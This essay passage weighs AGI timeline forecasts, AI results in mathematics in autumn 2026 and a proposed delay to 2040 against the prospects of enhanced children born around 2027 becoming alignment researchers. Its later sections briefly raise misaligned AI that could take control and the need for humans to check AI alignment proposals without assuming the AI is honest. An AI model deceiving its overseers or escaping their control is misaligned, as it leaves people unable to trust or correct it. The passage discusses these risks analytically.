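Scientists do most of their major work after they become active, so a cohort could become active before the event and still finish little of that work. Combining these odds with Jones's curves gives the average share of a cohort's lifetime major work that would be finished before the event. For children born in 2027, that share is about 37% on the panel's forecast, 11% with a 5% hazard and just over 1% with a 10% hazard.

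The choice of forecast therefore matters far more than the child's year of birth. Giving even a little weight to the slow forecasts raises the estimate substantially. Someone who is 90% sure that the yearly hazard is 10%, and gives the panel's forecast the remaining 10%, should put the 2027 cohort's chance of being in time at about 8%. More than half of that 8% comes from the panel's forecast.

### How far to trust the slow forecasts

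Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) compared predictions with about 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, because what they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen. If their five-year prediction for AGI is stretched in the same proportion, AGI would arrive between 2030 and 2040, when a child born in 2027 would be at most 13.

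Todd also checked his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

The expert panel had a similar problem. METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they take a human expert. The panel's median forecast was that this length would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

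Experts' underestimates of the next year's AI test scores don't prove that they are wrong about the chance of AGI taking many decades. A war, a strict law or an unsolved scientific problem could stop progress that had been ahead of schedule. If everything took half as long as the panel expects, though, the chance of no AGI by 2058 would fall from 49% to about 26%. Of those 26 points, 20 would be the panel's chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century.

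Forecasters have also been moving their dates quickly. In October 2025 the median on Metaculus's question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), was June 2033, with a 25% chance of a date after June 2045. By mid-2026 the later of those dates had moved almost nine years earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 by April 2026, and then to November 2027 by August. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the first of these changes to coding agents improving faster than the forecasters had expected. Because the late end of a forecast can move that far in under a year, and could move back if progress stalled, it is a weak basis for planning a career that starts in 2058.

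AI could also make human alignment researchers unnecessary well before it meets the panel's definition, which covers every office job from law to interior design. The chance that these researchers will still be needed in 2058 is therefore probably lower than the panel's 49%.

### What AI did in the autumn of 2026

AI has already progressed faster than most forecasts predicted in mathematics, one of the fields where enhanced children might have started research youngest. In a December 2024 survey described by Todd, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem. There were seven of these problems, each with a million-dollar prize. OpenAI solved one in September 2026, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

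*Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October, each solving a well-known open problem. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than OpenAI's that day, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

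Very few people expected the announcement of an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that someone at a dinner the evening before asked him whether an AI proof was still several years away. He told them not to be sure of such things any more. Eliezer Yudkowsky noted that, only a week before the announcement, forecasters had expected the proof in 2035.

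A trained person, Alpöge, still guided the approach, and Häggström describes the method as "judicious and patient prompting". But *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Nobody has published a comparison in which the same model worked on the problem alone or with a novice, so we can't tell how much his guidance mattered. It seems unlikely that each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts needed as much guidance.

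Alpöge supplied an experienced mathematician's judgement about which approach to try, and enhanced children would probably acquire that judgement last. If AI takes over the technical work first, being quick at it in their teens will be worth much less to them.

Mathematics is unusually favourable to AI, however, because a computer can check a proof. Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. A developer can quickly test whether a new training method produces a more capable model, but nobody has a comparable test of whether a model that behaves well today would still do so if it were powerful enough to take control.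 If Yudkowsky is right, research that brings the deadline closer will speed up before alignment research does. People might then have to do more of the alignment work themselves, in less time.

### The case for a long wait

Benson-Tilsen thinks it makes little sense to be more than about 80% confident that AGI will come within 15 years. He argues in the *FAQ* that current systems got most of their abilities by copying what people had already worked out. They are skilful roughly where there is a lot of human work to train on. They need far more examples than a person does to learn something new, and they are poor at forming new concepts. He therefore considers their rapid improvement weak evidence that anyone has found the ideas needed to build a mind that could work things out for itself.

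He develops the point about concepts in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), where he argues that a language model can combine its concepts in new ways but, unlike a person, doesn't rebuild them when they stop fitting. When a person says something sensible about an abstract branch of mathematics, we can infer that she has an intuitive grasp of the objects involved, but he thinks we can't infer the same about a model. He also rejects the argument that AGI must be near because nothing obvious stands in the way, pointing out that a bridge doesn't hold weight just because nothing prevents it from doing so.

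Carl Shulman has argued that AGI is more likely now because companies are increasing computing power so fast. Benson-Tilsen replies that this argument holds only if everything else AGI needs is growing as fast. He thinks AGI also needs several deep insights about intelligence, that each insight may depend on the one before, and that adding researchers hardly speeds up their discovery.

In the 2023 essay he gave AGI a 3% to 10% chance of arriving within 10 to 15 years and a further 40% to 45% over the following 45 or so, with a median of about 2075. He warned that he had almost no idea how much more understanding AGI would require. Mother Jones reported in its May and June 2026 issue that he put the odds at around 20% by 2050. His 2023 figures, spread evenly over the years, also give about 20% by 2050, so his estimate seems to have changed very little after three years of rapid progress.

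The results of that autumn count against part of his argument. Claude had no proof of the Riemann hypothesis to copy. One reader of the *FAQ* had already pointed out that a model can learn from problems whose writers can't solve them, as long as something can mark the answers, and so pick up skills that no human text contains. Benson-Tilsen allows for such training, and he could say that Claude combined existing techniques on a scale no person could manage. But if so, combining existing techniques is enough to solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 160 years, and the ability to form new concepts matters less for research than he supposed.

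Another part of his 2023 essay still holds. He said that the real signs of understanding appear in work that takes a long time, has no clear way to be scored and has few human examples. The Riemann proof had taken people a very long time, and there was no example of it to learn from, but it was easy to score. Most of what he considers important in alignment is not.

He also expects AI to do little to speed up the most important kinds of AI research, because writing code is not what limits them. METR's estimate is evidence against this, but it isn't decisive. AI could have doubled the speed of Anthropic's progress by making experiments quicker to run, without contributing any of the deep ideas he thinks are missing.

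His 20% is also for a more demanding event than the other forecasts, because his AGI would probably take over the world. AI could do most ordinary research for decades without becoming that powerful. A 20% chance of that kind of AGI by 2050 is low but defensible, whereas 20% would be very hard to defend after the autumn of 2026 as the chance that AI will be doing most research by 2050.

If he is right about both the long wait and the missing ability, enhanced children have their best chance of contributing to research. As they grew up, AI would do the work that can be checked, but people would still have to supply the new concepts.

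### Delaying superintelligence until 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed that governments delay superintelligence to 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, Kokotajlo and five co-authors want an international deal among the major powers, with a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Under the proposal, several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and openly instead of racing in secret. Kokotajlo said the companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model, so outsiders could check their safety work.

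Under the proposal, the delay would end in 2040, before any of the cohorts reached research age. The table shows how much longer it would have to last.

| Born | Age in 2040 | Extra years until active in research | Extra years until peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 20 | 11 | 20 |
| 2027 | 13 | 18 | 27 |
| 2035 | 5 | 26 | 35 |

If the onset age fell back to 23, as in 1900, a child born in 2027 would still need ten extra years. The oldest cohort would come closest, at 20, since the youngest person in Jones's data made their great achievement at 19. But that cohort is also the least enhanced.

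Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The total delay from that date would have to be 24 years for the oldest cohort, 31 for the next and 39 for the youngest. The panel and Metaculus forecasts already include some chance of a slowdown, so adding a delay of this length to their dates would be double counting. The AI Futures Project's forecasts don't include a slowdown.

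Even the shorter delay will be hard to get. The co-authors told Axios that they know Congress is gridlocked and relations with China are tense, and Semafor reports that people who want faster AI development have already criticised the plan. A deal that had held until 2040 might be easier to extend than it was to negotiate. But the pressure to end it would be greater by then, because more people would know how to build a superintelligence and the computers needed would be cheaper.

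Research would also change during the delay. In the co-authors' scenario, AI below the level of superintelligence keeps spreading, and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. By the time a child born in 2027 turned 13, AI would have been doing most of the research for years.

### Whether people would still matter

AI could do most research for some time before it makes human researchers useless. Metaculus forecasters expect about 28 months between a weaker form of AGI and superintelligence, but they give a one-in-four chance that the gap will be longer than 117 months, or nearly ten years. They also expect about 40% of Americans to have jobs five years after AGI, although only 28 people answered that question. They put the chance that humans will be extinct by then at 1%, but this figure deserves little weight because a forecaster who wrongly predicts survival will never lose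 points for it.

People might still be needed to check what AI produces. In mathematics, much of this doesn't require exceptional ability. Software confirmed the steps of the Riemann proof, so people mainly had to check that the theorem proved was the one they meant. No such software exists for alignment. If an AI proposed a way to make its successors safe, somebody would have to judge whether the argument was sound, without assuming that the AI was honest. An unusually able person might notice a flaw that others missed.

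But the need for such people would be greatest when AI first took over alignment research. Lifland and colleagues warn that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build better AI would be extremely dangerous. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, even the oldest cohort will be seven. For a child born in 2027 to become one of the checkers, AI would have to remain capable enough to do the research, too untrustworthy to work unsupervised and weak enough for people to control for three decades. A long international slowdown might produce such a period, but it is hard to see what else would.

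AI may also soon take over choosing which problems to work on. Lifland and colleagues' model includes "research taste", roughly the ability to pick good experiments. When they adjusted the model to fit METR's estimate, AI typically matched the median researcher's taste by September 2026 in the model's forecasts.

Even if AI did all the research, people might still decide what it should be for, because that depends on what they want. An enhanced adult could help by explaining the options or noticing consequences others had missed, but she would have no more right than anyone else to decide. She would not need a research career before taking part, and a child born in 2027 will be old enough to vote in 2045.
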